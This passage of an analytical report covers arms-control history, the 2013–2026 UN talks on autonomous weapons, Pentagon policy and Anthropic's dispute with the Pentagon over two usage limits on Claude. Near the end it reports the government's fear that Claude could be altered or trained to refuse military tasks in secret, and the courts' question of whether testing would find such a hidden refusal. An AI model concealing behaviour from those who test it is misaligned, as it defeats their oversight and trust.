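| Biological weapons, 1972 | Unclear; the Americans had stopped | Uncertain, and only if the work stayed secret | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
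| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | No race | Little for most members | Five members left when they feared invasion |

The most useful comparison is within the 1972 negotiations, where the same governments limited missile defences but not multiple warheads. They distrusted each other just as much on both issues, so general hostility cannot explain the difference. The American lead in multiple warheads can explain it, and so can the difficulty of counting them, but these causes are hard to separate because American testing created both. A test ban in early 1968 would have been easier to check and would have left neither side with a finished weapon.

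As with explosive bullets and blinding lasers, countries that were ahead did not always refuse limits. Britain gave up its naval lead because it expected to lose it anyway. The United States expected to win the race but did not want to pay for it, so it agreed to stop. These examples support a narrower version of the race argument, in which leaders resist equal limits when they think their advantage is valuable, affordable and likely to last. They can be wrong about all of this, as Kissinger came to believe.

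Most of the cases here ended with a treaty, so they show that states can reach one during an active race, but not how often a race prevents one. The failed naval talks of 1927, the disarmament conference of 1932–34 and the lack of a limit on multiple warheads only partly offset this bias toward successes.

Saving money was a strong motive for limiting navies and missile defences, but it may be a weaker one for limiting autonomous weapons. A battleship was a large item in a national budget, so finance ministers had a reason to support a treaty. Small drones are cheap, and an army may see them as a way to save money. The naval comparison fits large autonomous aircraft and ships better. If a treaty limited only those, governments would probably put more effort into whatever it left out, such as swarms of small drones or better software for the aircraft they could keep, as they did earlier with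 cruisers and multiple warheads.

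## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The naval powers could agree on fleet sizes in 1922 partly because each had something to trade. The talks on autonomous weapons involve all 128 parties to the CCW. Most of them have little to offer the United States or Russia in return for a limit, and any of them can block a decision. By November 2026 the parties had agreed on a description of the weapons and a plan to write an "instrument" by 2028, but not on any limits.

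### Slow progress to 2025

The parties took up the subject in 2013. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

Many governments tried to go further at the end of 2021 but failed. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those opposed.

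Two years later both camps accepted the mandate for "elements of an instrument" (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). Governments that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while the rest could treat them as advice.

In 2024 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that the 2025 sessions focused on how to describe the weapons and on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on calling the weapons "lethal", a word in the group's title and mandate. The word could narrow any rule, since a government might argue that a drone meant only to disable vehicles falls outside it.

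By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The parties did little to build on this at their annual meeting that November. They met for 31 minutes, skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

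### The draft before the March session

The group met from 2 to 6 March 2026 for its second-to-last session, which Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, described as the final stretch. Delegates worked from the *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a draft dated 18 December (GGE on LAWS, 2025). It described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that work together and can find, choose and attack a target without anyone intervening.

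The draft opened with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets them make concessions on one point before they know what they will get on another. But the rule also let a government accept a paragraph for two years and then withdraw its agreement in the last week, when the others had no time left to bargain.

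Support for negotiations kept growing. By August more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). Those 66 were a bare majority of the 128 parties, but the consensus rule required all of them to agree.

### What the September report lost

The last session began on 31 August and ended in the early hours of 5 September with a report that every party accepted. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called it "significantly watered down".

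The Washington Post reported on 26 September that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards. One was a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary by the news agency IANS. Delegates had described other losses a week after the session, in the preparatory meeting's debate, which the United Nations transcribed. They did not name the governments responsible, but Austria's delegate said that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

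| Subject | What the report kept | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law | Human review of targets selected by AI; human authorisation of major changes to a weapon's mission or targets |
| How the weapon behaves | Measures to reduce risk, including bias | References to reliability, predictability and traceability |
| Legal limits | Humanitarian law applies, and people remain accountable | A clear ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit; legal review after a system is modified |
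| Ethics | – | Ethical considerations |

The American delegate said some of the gaps, such as how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons, were due to a lack of time. France and Norway, which both supported negotiations, partly agreed. France listed modifications among the subjects that experts still had to explore, and Norway said some measures were not ready in time. But a lack of time cannot explain why the draft dropped reliability and predictability, which Brazil's delegate said every earlier version had included.

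Race pressure could explain some of the cuts. Requiring a person to review each target slows an attack, and requiring a legal review after each modification slows the software updates armies use to try to outpace each other. Traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what a weapon did and why, slows armies much less. A government might object to traceability because it doesn't want to give investigators evidence, whether or not it has a rival.

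The cuts also weaken the claim that the objectors opposed the text only because they think existing law is enough. If that were true, they should have accepted a text that restated the law, but they did not accept the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects, which Brazil saw as a restatement. However, they did accept the general principles, and they may sincerely disagree with Brazil about what the law already requires.

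### The October vote

On 29 October, the General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5 for negotiations. Only five governments, including the United States, Russia and Israel, openly opposed negotiations in a forum where they could not block them. The vote could not change the CCW's rules.

Britain and India, which were among the opponents in 2021, did not vote against. The two decisions differed, and a state can dislike a treaty without voting against talks. Still, if growing military competition were steadily hardening opinion, more of the capable states should have joined the opposition by 2026.

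### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November Review Conference start negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed the proposal early in the week and that a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline.

Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the conference, on the Monday, in a dispute over the rights of observers (organisations and non-member states that attend without a vote), according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) and Løvold. Løvold reports that the wording then changed as follows.

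| When | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments", mainly to clarify or codify existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
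| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

The majority first gave up its call for a treaty, and by two in the morning the text no longer included a commitment to one. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", though the phrase closely matches the CCW's own full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

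Distrust of rivals does not explain these last objections well. A government that fears cheating has reason to avoid a binding limit, but the two o'clock text left open whether the instrument would be binding, and Russia could have blocked the instrument later or declined to join. Russia may have feared that formal negotiations would build momentum and make a later refusal more embarrassing. Delegates also heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some suspected a tactic, because a negotiator who says his government has not authorized him to agree can extract more concessions. In September Russia's delegate had already said that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions".

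It is less clear how far the United States would have gone alone. The legal news service Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Russia spoke repeatedly on the last day, and that Russian and US delegates gathered around the Swiss chair as the deadline neared. Once Russia had refused, no other government had to reveal whether it would have refused too.

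### What the mandate to 2028 leaves open

Under the new mandate, the group is supposed to write the instrument itself in 2027 and 2028, a small step beyond the "elements of an instrument" it had been writing since 2023 under the old mandate.

The missing word "protocol" is a greater loss than the change of verb. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. The verb did not prevent a treaty, and the committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention.

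According to Jurist, the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will decide between them only when the drafting ends. The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will contain new prohibitions or only explain existing law. Supporters can try to restore the safeguards cut in September, and opponents can try to remove more of the draft. The September report also left out a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross and many campaigners want.

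Any party can still veto a protocol. A deadline gives the majority little leverage, because opponents lose nothing if the deadline passes without agreement. A non-binding result in 2028 would suit them, and after two more years of talks, supporters of a protocol might accept one to avoid leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, made that argument in November when he said delegates could not leave "with empty hands".

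The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, ABC News reported. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

### What governments say they want

More than twenty governments spoke in the September debate. Opponents of a treaty spoke about law, time and procedure, and no government gave a rival's weapons as a reason for refusing one.

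The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. Its delegate stressed further work on how existing rules apply and did not ask for new ones. The administration has also objected to international supervision as such. It voted against the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, which set up only a three-day meeting to exchange views. The US delegation said the text risked leading to global governance of the subject, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

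**Russia** said that people should control these weapons but that each state should decide how. It has been more open than the others about its military interests. Jurist notes that in November it cited its 2024 working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

**China** supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. This committed China to very little, though it sounds more favourable than the American or Russian position. In 2022 China proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, with features such as being impossible to switch off once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them very little.

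**Israel** emphasised that the September report did not prejudge the nature of any later instrument, and offered to continue the discussion. It gave no detailed reason for opposing a treaty. The Reuters article in the Straits Times lists Israel, the United States and Russia as big arms producers that oppose binding rules.

**India** wanted more time and warned against hindering legitimate research or stigmatising new technology. It also opposed a parallel set of rules outside the CCW.

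**The United Kingdom** warmly welcomed the September report and wanted a mandate with broad support. Its delegate neither demanded nor ruled out a binding instrument.

Pakistan has called for a ban since 2013, and in November it pressed the conference to decide. Ukraine, which has fielded weapons with some autonomy in its war with Russia, did not speak in the September debate.

The seven proposers argued that people must keep control over the use of force and that general rules need to become specific ones. Mexico's delegate wanted better guarantees of predictability, and New Zealand's wanted some weapons banned and others regulated. None of the seven is a major military power, and none is fighting a war with a neighbour. They would therefore give up less under a treaty than Ukraine or Israel would, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

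### Whether threatened states refuse

If distrust of rivals were the main obstacle, the states in most danger should be the most reluctant to accept binding rules. The table compares each state's military situation with its position in 2026. The entries in the last column are judgements, and several could reasonably be different.

| State | Military situation | Position on binding rules | Best fit |
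|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong lead over most states | Against | Ambition, or dislike of outside control |
| Russia | At war, with a large drone industry | Against | Military value or ambition |
| China | The main American rival | Favours rules in principle | Unclear, since others blocked the treaty |
| Israel | Often at war, ahead of its neighbours in technology | Against | Military value or ambition |
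| India | Faces China and Pakistan | Wants more deliberation | Distrust, in part |
| United Kingdom | At peace, in a strong alliance | Open to several outcomes | No clear race motive |
| Pakistan | Weaker than India | In favour | A state behind seeking a limit |
| Ukraine | Fighting an invasion | Silent in September | Unclear |
| The seven proposers | Less exposed | In favour | Low cost of restraint |

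The danger a state faces is, on its own, a poor predictor of its position. India and Pakistan threaten each other but take different positions. Norway borders Russia, yet it worked with Brazil and Ireland on a statement by 47 states calling for negotiations, and said that a binding instrument should be an aim. South Korea, which faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, was more cautious and stressed the importance of "bringing all major states into the process".

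A state's place in the race explains its position somewhat better. Pakistan is behind its main rival and wants a limit, while the United States and Israel are ahead of most of theirs and do not. China is the hardest case to explain this way. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an opinion piece from a Canadian think tank, argues that China is well ahead of the United States in some areas of capability, so by this logic it should resist limits. But China could speak favourably of new rules in 2026 because it knew that Russia and the United States would block them. How it would respond to a real prospect of a treaty remains unknown.

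South Korea and Singapore came closest to the classic race argument, which rests on the fear of accepting limits that rivals do not. Both worried about a rule that the most capable states would not join. This fear leads cautious states to delay a treaty, but it would disappear if the leading powers signed. It therefore explains the hesitation of several middle powers better than it explains the refusal of the United States and Russia.

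Reportedly, neither the American nor the Russian delegation asked for inspections in November or offered to accept a limit if the other did. A government that wanted mutual restraint but distrusted its rival would have reason to explore such terms, so the omission suggests that the two governments were motivated by ambition or attachment to the weapon. But both may have thought verification was hopeless and seen no point in asking.

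### Declarations in Spain and Lima

Governments have also pursued non-binding agreements, mainly through a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of principles, and the United States and China both declined (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*).

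BTW Media reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they feared being at a disadvantage if adversaries did not follow the same rules. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that he said rapid Russian and Chinese progress made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

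The Netherlands, Ukraine, South Korea and Britain signed anyway. Ukraine had the most immediate reason to fear falling behind. The principles required little of these countries, so signing them doesn't prove that they would accept a binding limit, but it does show that a government facing a serious threat can still endorse common standards.

The refusals are more revealing, because signing would have created no legal obligation and no state could have vetoed the declaration. A country worried that rivals would cheat had little to lose by signing, unless it expected to honour the principles while others ignored them. The United States had endorsed the results of the two previous summits, in 2023 and 2024, and China had endorsed the first. The rivalry between them was already intense in 2023, so rivalry alone cannot explain why either stopped signing.

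However, fifty countries at the summit did not sign, and most of them are not competing to lead in military AI. Some may have found the text too weak, disliked the forum or run out of time to consult their governments. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how much the military AI race discourages countries from accepting rules.

The United States and China had reached a narrower agreement on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement creates no legal duty and includes no verification. It also leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces, for example to analyse warnings of an attack.

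The United States later voted against a UN text on the same subject. It had changed presidents in the meantime, but the UN text was also a request for a commitment from a majority without nuclear weapons, whereas in Lima two nuclear powers had made a promise to each other on their own terms. France and the United Kingdom also voted against the UN text, which suggests that nuclear powers may dislike instructions from other states even on a point they accept. This motive is separate from any race, and it matches the American complaint about global governance.

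### What the veto explains

Wide support produced little because decisions required consensus. During the November conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Jurist. With majority voting, the conference could probably have started negotiations on a protocol.

It also explains the kind of text that emerged. Supporters had to keep making concessions until no government objected, and each concession applied to everyone. The 163 votes in October did not help them, because the government that cared least about reaching an agreement set the terms.

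Before the final year, *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article in Løvold's newsletter Spoiler Alert, argued that the CCW could not produce any agreement given its consensus rule and the tensions at the time. That went slightly too far, since all the parties agreed on the September report and the November mandate. But they could not agree on anything that the United States or Russia strongly opposed.

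The veto does not explain why those two governments objected. They also voted no at the General Assembly, where they had no veto, and the United States declined to sign in Spain, where no government had one. Changing the voting rule would probably have produced a treaty without them. The evidence fits ambition, military value and resistance to outside rules as motives better than it fits fear that a rival would cheat. It can't distinguish among the first three, because each leads a government to refuse early and offer no terms.

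Race pressure may still affect the talks indirectly. A government might value these weapons mainly because it expects to face rivals that have them, even if its diplomats speak only about law. American officials warned in 2023 that a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it. Diplomatic records rarely settle how much a government fears falling behind, and its decisions at home about what to buy and which firms to support are a better guide.

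### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters who have lost patience with consensus have two main routes. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose a protocol to the UN Secretary-General. He asks the other parties for their views, and if a majority of the parties agree (65, according to Stop Killer Robots), he must call a conference open to all states. In September, Panama's delegate suggested exploring this route.

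The 66 parties that had agreed to negotiate on the basis of the draft would just reach the threshold, and the 98 states counted in November would pass it comfortably if most of them are parties. But states that are ready to negotiate with everyone may not be willing to override Russia and the United States. Under Article 8, such a conference also adopts a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore attend and argue that they could still veto the protocol.

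The other route is a separate treaty, negotiated either through the General Assembly or at a conference that supporters organise themselves. Supporters could then choose majority voting and restore the safeguards lost in September. The landmine treaty began this way and changed what many armies did, though the largest military powers stayed out and several members left when they feared invasion.

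Some governments that want binding rules don't want to leave the CCW. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Norway called the CCW "uniquely well suited" to the task. Russia said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, a position that serves its interests because it can block decisions in the CCW.

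The case against a separate treaty is strongest where states face the most pressure to keep up with rivals. A treaty that bound Finland but not Russia would not slow Russia's programme, and it would leave Finland with fewer options in a war. A separate treaty would mainly attract states that face little danger, and other members might withdraw in a crisis.

A treaty without the major powers could still do some good. Autonomous drones are cheap and many countries can make them, so an agreement among a hundred states would restrain many possible makers and buyers. The treaty could require members to stop exporting the weapons and the parts made for them. US allies that joined might also have to refuse to take part in some joint operations, which would put a little pressure on the US government. These effects would be slow, and none would stop the major powers from building the weapons for themselves.

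Negotiators could attract threatened states by making the treaty apply only in wars between its members, as governments did with exploding bullets in 1868. Finland could then join without giving up any means of defence against Russia. But civilians in a war with a non-member would lose the treaty's protection, and armies would keep developing the weapons for use against non-members. Negotiators could reduce these problems by making some duties, such as the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can control, apply in every war, and the rest only in wars between members.

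Supporters also have to decide whether to wait until 2028. Suppose a weak protocol that included the major powers would do three times as much good as a strong treaty without them. If supporters could pursue just one, the protocol would be better only if it were more than a third as likely to succeed as the treaty. That is hard to believe after the events of November. But governments can prepare a separate treaty while the expert group works, and the threat to leave could make opponents in the CCW more flexible.

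Even without a treaty, governments outside the great powers can agree on practical standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* argues that middle powers should use the REAIM summits to build expertise and common rules, regardless of how far the United States and China take part. They could share methods for testing weapons or write the lost requirements for predictability and traceability into their own purchasing contracts, since buyers have reason to want drones that behave predictably whatever their rivals do.

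## How governments and firms act under pressure at home

When governments and firms loosen limits they set for themselves, no other country can veto the change or be blamed for it. In the United States, the Pentagon is rewriting its main policy on autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI have dropped bans on military work. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, lost government business in 2026 after refusing to drop its last two limits. China has published much less about its rules.

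### The Pentagon's 2023 directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It bans no type of weapon, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, though many people believe the policy requires one.

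The main constraint is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development can begin, and three officials must approve it again before troops receive it. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, the targets or the mission, the review starts over. The weapon also has to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from its operator.

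The exemptions are wide. The review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, where a person picks the target. It also leaves out supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The directive as a whole does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

The 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The Biden administration therefore kept its own rules, and explained them in more detail, during intense rivalry with China. This is weak evidence against the idea that rivalry always erodes limits, because rules that forbid no weapon mainly add time and paperwork for the armed forces.

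### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The policy had never had a fixed revision schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Trump gave two reasons for speeding up military AI in general. He said that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy", and that competitors had meanwhile deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country. The complaint about competitors suggests distrust, since it implies that America would be alone in holding back. But Trump also promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which suggests ambition. A government seeking that advantage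 would not be satisfied if China adopted the same safeguards.

Members of Congress have been more explicit about China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists it first among "increasingly aligned adversaries" and criticizes the "lagging pace of acquisitions". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any discussion of the directive had to include what adversaries were doing, "because we're going to have to be able to respond". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a similar argument by American delegates in Geneva, who said that fixed standards of control would weaken their forces against adversaries who accept none.

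It is too early to say whether the revision will loosen the rules. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's references to civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the previous update while at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was not as worried, because he trusted the military to want weapons that work reliably. He has a point about failures that endanger American troops, but an army has less reason of its own to worry about a weapon that works as designed but often misidentifies civilians.

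The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and by late September the government had not published a new version, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Tan also notes that several clauses of the 2023 directive resemble the safeguards that American and Russian diplomats had removed from the Geneva text earlier that month.

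Fear of unequal limits doesn't easily explain this overlap. A government that already follows a rule, and worries that its rivals do not, should welcome the rule in an international text. The American delegation may have wanted to keep Washington free to change its own policy, which was under revision that week. It may also have objected to any outside standard, including one it already met.

Congress has meanwhile tried to make some of the limits permanent. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senior Democrats wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

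| | 2023 directive | June 2026 memorandum | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Respect for the chain of command | The same phrase as in 2023, plus supervision and a way to stop the weapon |
| Review of new weapons | Senior officials approve them twice | Left to the revised directive | Writes the 2023 review into law |
| Records | Technology that staff can audit | Testing and monitoring in general terms | Data on how the weapon selected its targets, and a register of failures |
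| Who can undo it | The Pentagon | The president | Congress |

The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Yet the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, so its members evidently saw no contradiction between competing and keeping rules. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

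Limits on military AI can weaken without any change in their wording. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that oversees weapons testing. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. If the office loses most of its staff, it will probably test less thoroughly or take longer, and commanders in a hurry will resent the delay.

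The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

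Hegseth argued for the command mainly on grounds of military value. He compared cheap drones to the English longbows that defeated French knights at Agincourt in 1415, and the memo lists "winning the cost exchange" as part of the command's mission. An army could want that even if its rivals had no drones. Once the command exists, its commander, careers and budget will depend on autonomous weapons. CNAS listed the absence of such an office as one advantage of setting limits early.

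### What China has published

China has published goals and general principles for military AI, but no detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to have civilian and military researchers share technology. A 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon" and accused the United States of innovating "in pursuit of absolute military superiority". So each government has justified its programme partly by pointing to the other's.

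In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged large countries not to seek absolute military advantage and said that weapons should remain under human control. The paper, which was addressed to other governments, does not explain who in the Chinese armed forces approves a new weapon, what tests it must pass or what happens when it fails.

Trump's statement that competitors show little regard for human oversight may be true of China, but his memorandum gives no examples. The lack of a published Chinese directive does not prove the claim, because armies keep many of their rules secret. Outsiders also cannot see how strictly the Pentagon applies its own review, but they can read the procedure, and members of Congress can question officials about it.

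More is known about China's civilian rules. In April 2023 regulators proposed strict requirements for companies offering generative AI. The final version that July was milder and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public, apparently because regulators did not want to hold back an industry the government considers strategic. Competition can also lead to more state control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large firms towards core technologies such as AI. This evidence does not show how China's army treats autonomous weapons.

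### Google and OpenAI drop their bans

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons.

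Competition with China was not new in 2025. China had announced its goal of world leadership a year before Google made the pledge, and Google kept the pledge for nearly seven years. By the time Google dropped it, the company had a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and a new administration had been in office for two weeks. A company that wants military customers can easily present such a decision as patriotic, though its executives may also believe what they wrote.

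OpenAI changed its rules earlier and in smaller steps. Until January 2024 it banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then deleted that phrase but continued to forbid using its models to develop weapons. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

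OpenAI has also used the language of a race. Abiri reports that in March 2025 the company warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". But the warning was part of advice on national AI policy, written more than a year after OpenAI lifted its ban on military use, so it is poor evidence of why the company lifted the ban.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had loosened its rules for the government too. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

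The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest public account of what followed. The table adds the later court dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | He gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
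| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth says he will label the company a "supply chain risk"; OpenAI announces a deal with the Pentagon |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California temporarily blocks one form of the designation |
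| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend another form |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Anthropic's main argument, which Amodei made to the Pentagon, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. It described its limits on both uses as contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

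The Pentagon objected to Anthropic having a say in military decisions, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said the company's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Michael also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war.

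Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less about the weapons themselves. In February, WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, Anthropic's limit would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. But "human involvement" can mean as little as a person launching the weapon, and officials may have wanted to be free to change their plans later.

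When Trump and Hegseth announced the measures against Anthropic, they wrote about the president's authority, the lives of American troops and the politics of a "radical left" company. They were angry that Anthropic had not obeyed, and neither mentioned China or any other rival. Foreign competition may still have influenced them, since it is part of the reason the Pentagon wants AI quickly.

### What the courts decided

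The two courts considered different laws, but both let the government exclude a supplier whose products might put government systems at risk. No American company had been designated a supply chain risk before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as a product essential to national security three days before announcing the designation, and that talks continued even after he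 made the designation formal. "None of that is consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur," she wrote, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) also quotes.

A month later the Washington court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and exclude it from defence work. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

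The judges' findings conflict less than their rulings do. Lin relied heavily on the fact that a model does not change after delivery. Katsas wrote about the model's design, and a company could in principle train a future version to refuse certain military tasks. Lin would answer that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it. Neither court could settle the technical question of whether such tests would find a carefully hidden refusal.

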